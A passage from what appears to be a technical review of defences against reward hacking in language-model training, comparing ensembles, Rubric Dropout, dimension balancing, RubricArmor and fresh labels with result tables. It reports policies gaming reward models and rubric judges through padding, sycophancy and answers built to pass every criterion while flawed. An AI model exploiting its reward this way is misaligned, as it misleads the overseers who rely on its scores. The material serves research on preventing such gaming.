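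Disagreement within the ensemble of reward models supports the explanation that policies exploit the errors of individual members. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when policies were trained on the average score, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Four or five members were enough, and larger reward models also benefited from ensembling.

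An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members make. Suppose each member's score is the sum of true quality, an error shared by all members and an error of its own, and that these three are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Best-of-100 with one reward model then raises quality by 1.45 standard deviations. Averaging five models raises it by 1.69, and averaging infinitely many by 1.77, compared with 2.51 for a score that measured quality perfectly. The variance penalty doesn't help with the shared error either, because that error doesn't make the members' scores differ.

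Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward-model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Members trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors. If labellers prefer longer answers, five reward models will learn to score longer answers higher as reliably as one would. Coste and colleagues' experiment was a favourable test for ensembles because they reversed labels at random, which leaves no such consistent preference to learn.

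### Leaving out criteria at random

When a rubric's criteria stay the same throughout training, a trick that satisfies one of them raises the score every time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the reward less predictable by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. They score all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those scores with one another. The judge still marks every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra compute.

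They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on different prompts and rubrics from HealthBench-Hard and the science benchmark ResearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as the training judge, provided the gold score. Without dropout, the 8B model's medical gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's scores for the same test answers rose to 72%. The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600.

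| Model and test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science test, the 8B model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Stopping at the peak would have helped far more, since the model scored 67.5 there without dropout and 69.8 with it. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't afford a gold judge to find the peak. The training judge's scores didn't show when to stop, because it credited the 8B policies with 95% to 98% of their training rubrics in all these runs.

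The medical gains are uncertain. Yang and colleagues usually trained one policy per setting, but they trained the 4B medical policy twice with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, which is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. Differences of one or two points in the table could easily be chance. The 7-point gain for the 8B science policy is more convincing, and it came mostly from criteria that require real content. For example, the gold judge passed 55.9% of criteria that required a comparison, up from 41.9%.

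Dropout works less well when criteria repeat each other. If three criteria express the same requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only about one time in eight, so the policy usually still earns credit for meeting it. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a whole, so the requirement is removed half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of model and subject. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two pairs of 4B medical runs, and in the earlier pair ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

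Yang and colleagues' analysis suggests that dropout can't remove the average effect of a lenient judge's false credit or make up for criteria that nobody wrote. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, leaving out criteria at random changes only the scale of the average training signal. Otherwise it just adds noise, most of all when an answer's lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Removing too many criteria also does harm. The medical score was half a point lower with 60% dropout than with none.

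Concentrating the reward on certain criteria worked worse than spreading it across them. The POW3R method gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a policy's current answers. Yang and colleagues tested a simplified version, and the 8B medical policy averaged 27.0, about a point lower than when it was trained with the unmodified rubric. They suggest that the criteria that separate answers best may be the ones the policy is learning to game.

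### Balancing the parts of a rubric

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort rubric criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. As Qwen3-4B trained, its total score kept rising, but its communication style score stalled and its score on conciseness criteria fell. Dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria dominated the total, so the model could raise its score by adding material, even when this made its responses harder to read.

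One remedy compares answers within each rubric dimension. It subtracts the group's average from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and then averages the results across dimensions with equal weight. If factual criteria carry 90% of a rubric's weight and style criteria 10%, the two dimensions still count equally in this average.

| Answer | Facts | Style | Weighted total | Balanced score |
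|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.86 |

A, which is slightly more factual but badly written, narrowly beats B on the weighted total but clearly loses on the balanced score. Whether that is an improvement depends on the task, because equal weights also allow better style to offset worse facts in a medical answer.

Xia and colleagues compared their method with Rubric Dropout, using GPT-4.1 mini as the training judge. The table gives average scores for steps 400 to 600. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with known answers, so its scores depend least on a judge's subjective grading.

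| Training | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary rubric score | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| 30% dropout | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| 50% dropout | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Balanced dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Balancing did best on chat and science, and about as well as dropout in medicine, where the rubrics were already the most balanced. The table is also an independent test of Rubric Dropout, which improved all four scores. But not all of these gains come from reducing over-optimisation. On ResearchQA there was hardly any decline to prevent, because the policy trained on the ordinary rubric score averaged only 0.4 points below its own peak.

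When Xia and colleagues averaged the dimension scores without first dividing by the standard deviation, the chat score fell to 64.8, below the result for the ordinary rubric. They attribute this to dimensions with widely varying scores, which dominate a plain average.

Each rubric covered only two to five dimensions, and balancing can't restore the ones it leaves out. For chat, the researchers therefore added the score of a general reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. To avoid rewarding the same qualities twice, they kept only the part of this score that the rubric's dimensions couldn't predict and used it as an extra dimension. The combination averaged 79.6 on Arena-Hard.

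Most of that gain came from the reward model, which scored 77.1 without any rubric. Simply adding it to the rubric score gave 78.1. Arena-Hard also favours a preference-based reward because it measures which answer a judge prefers, and Liu and colleagues' policies showed how far that judgement can be fooled. Adding a reward model also brings its own errors into the score. The method treats whatever the rubric can't predict as a missing quality, but it could equally be a bias towards a certain style.

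### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can use another model to find the gaps in a rubric before a policy does. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method for this, called RubricArmor. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A second model confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. A third then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds, stopping early if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

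In one example, a question asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds a check for the false statement.

The researchers measured rubric quality by how often the rubric gave the better of two answers a higher score, counting ties as half. They averaged this rate over nine sets of comparisons covering subjects such as reasoning, programming and safety.

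| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Refined by comparing good answers, as in *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor without written attack answers | 71.7% |
| RubricArmor with written answers but no aim to attack | 72.8% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Both parts of the attack therefore seem to matter. Models revised rubrics best when they had to respond to a specific bad answer designed to pass. RubricArmor did not always score highest, and on reasoning questions it was a point behind the method from *Chasing the Tail*.

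Accuracy on fixed pairs has predicted over-optimisation poorly in other studies, so the training results are more relevant. Policies trained on RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of 15 settings, across three policy models. This is good evidence that the rubrics are more useful for training, but better benchmark scores alone don't rule out a decline in quality over a longer training run.

By default, the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played every role in the repair process. If it doesn't detect a defect, it won't report it as an attacker or confirm it as a judge. This could be a serious weakness, since Qin and colleagues' count of faulty rubrics more than doubled when they changed only the checking model. Using models from different companies for the attack and the check might reduce the problem. Repairing a rubric also doesn't stop the training judge from misreading answers.

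### Fresh labels during training

A developer can let a policy exploit the score and then collect new judgements on its latest answers, without having to predict the exploit. In the example of the four replies, the base model gives the padded reply 1% of the time, so only about 20 of 1,000 random pairs of its answers compare the padded reply with a different one. Best-of-100 gives the padded reply 63% of the time, so 1,000 pairs of its answers include about 460 such comparisons. A reward model trained on judgements of these pairs would soon learn to rank the padded reply below the sound one, and best-of-100 would then return the sound reply almost every time.

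New labels therefore provide the most information about the errors that optimisation has found. Retraining doesn't remove every error, because the new reward model will also misjudge some answers that are still rare. If a reply too rare to appear in the first round gets the highest score in the second, the same process begins again. The developer must therefore keep paying for labels as long as training continues.

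In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, retraining the reward model removed most, but not all, of the added sycophancy. The retraining used examples from a deliberate attacker rather than labels gathered as the policy trained. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels in advance and left open whether ensembles would still help a developer who keeps retraining the reward model.

Fresh labels also correct only mistakes that the labellers can see. If people prefer the padded reply because it sounds confident, new comparisons will teach the reward model to rate it even higher. The thumbs-up ratings used in OpenAI's GPT-4o update were also fresh human feedback, and they may have made the model more sycophantic.

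### Costs and remaining failures

More than one team has found some benefit from soft selection, ensembles and Rubric Dropout. Only the teams that developed dimension balancing and RubricArmor have reported gains from them. The experiments used different models, prompts and gold scores, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared across methods. In the table, the gold score is whatever the researchers used to check the result.

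| Method | What it changes | Main cost | Gold score | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared selection | How steeply an answer's probability rises with its score | Extra answers, and tuning the strength | Mathematics and knowledge benchmarks | Errors common in the base model's own answers |
| Soft best-of-n | How greedily it picks among n answers | n answers per prompt, and gold scores for tuning | 7B reward model | Lost quality if λ is too low, decline if it is too high |
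| Ensemble | The reward model's score | Training and running about five reward models | 7B reward model | A blind spot that all members share |
| Rubric Dropout | Which criteria count at each step | Almost none | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with other rubrics | An omitted criterion, a lenient judge, and a slower decline |
| Dimension balancing | The weight of each part of the rubric | Sorting the criteria once | Four benchmarks, one with known answers | An omitted dimension, or equal weight for unequal needs |
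| Added preference score | The qualities that the reward covers | A suitable reward model | Arena-Hard | The added reward model's own biases |
| RubricArmor | The criteria themselves | Up to seven rounds of attack and repair per prompt | Pairs of better and worse answers, and benchmarks after training | A defect that its models don't recognise |
| Fresh labels | The reward model's training data | Repeated labelling and retraining | Measured rates of sycophancy and cheating | A mistake that the labellers share |
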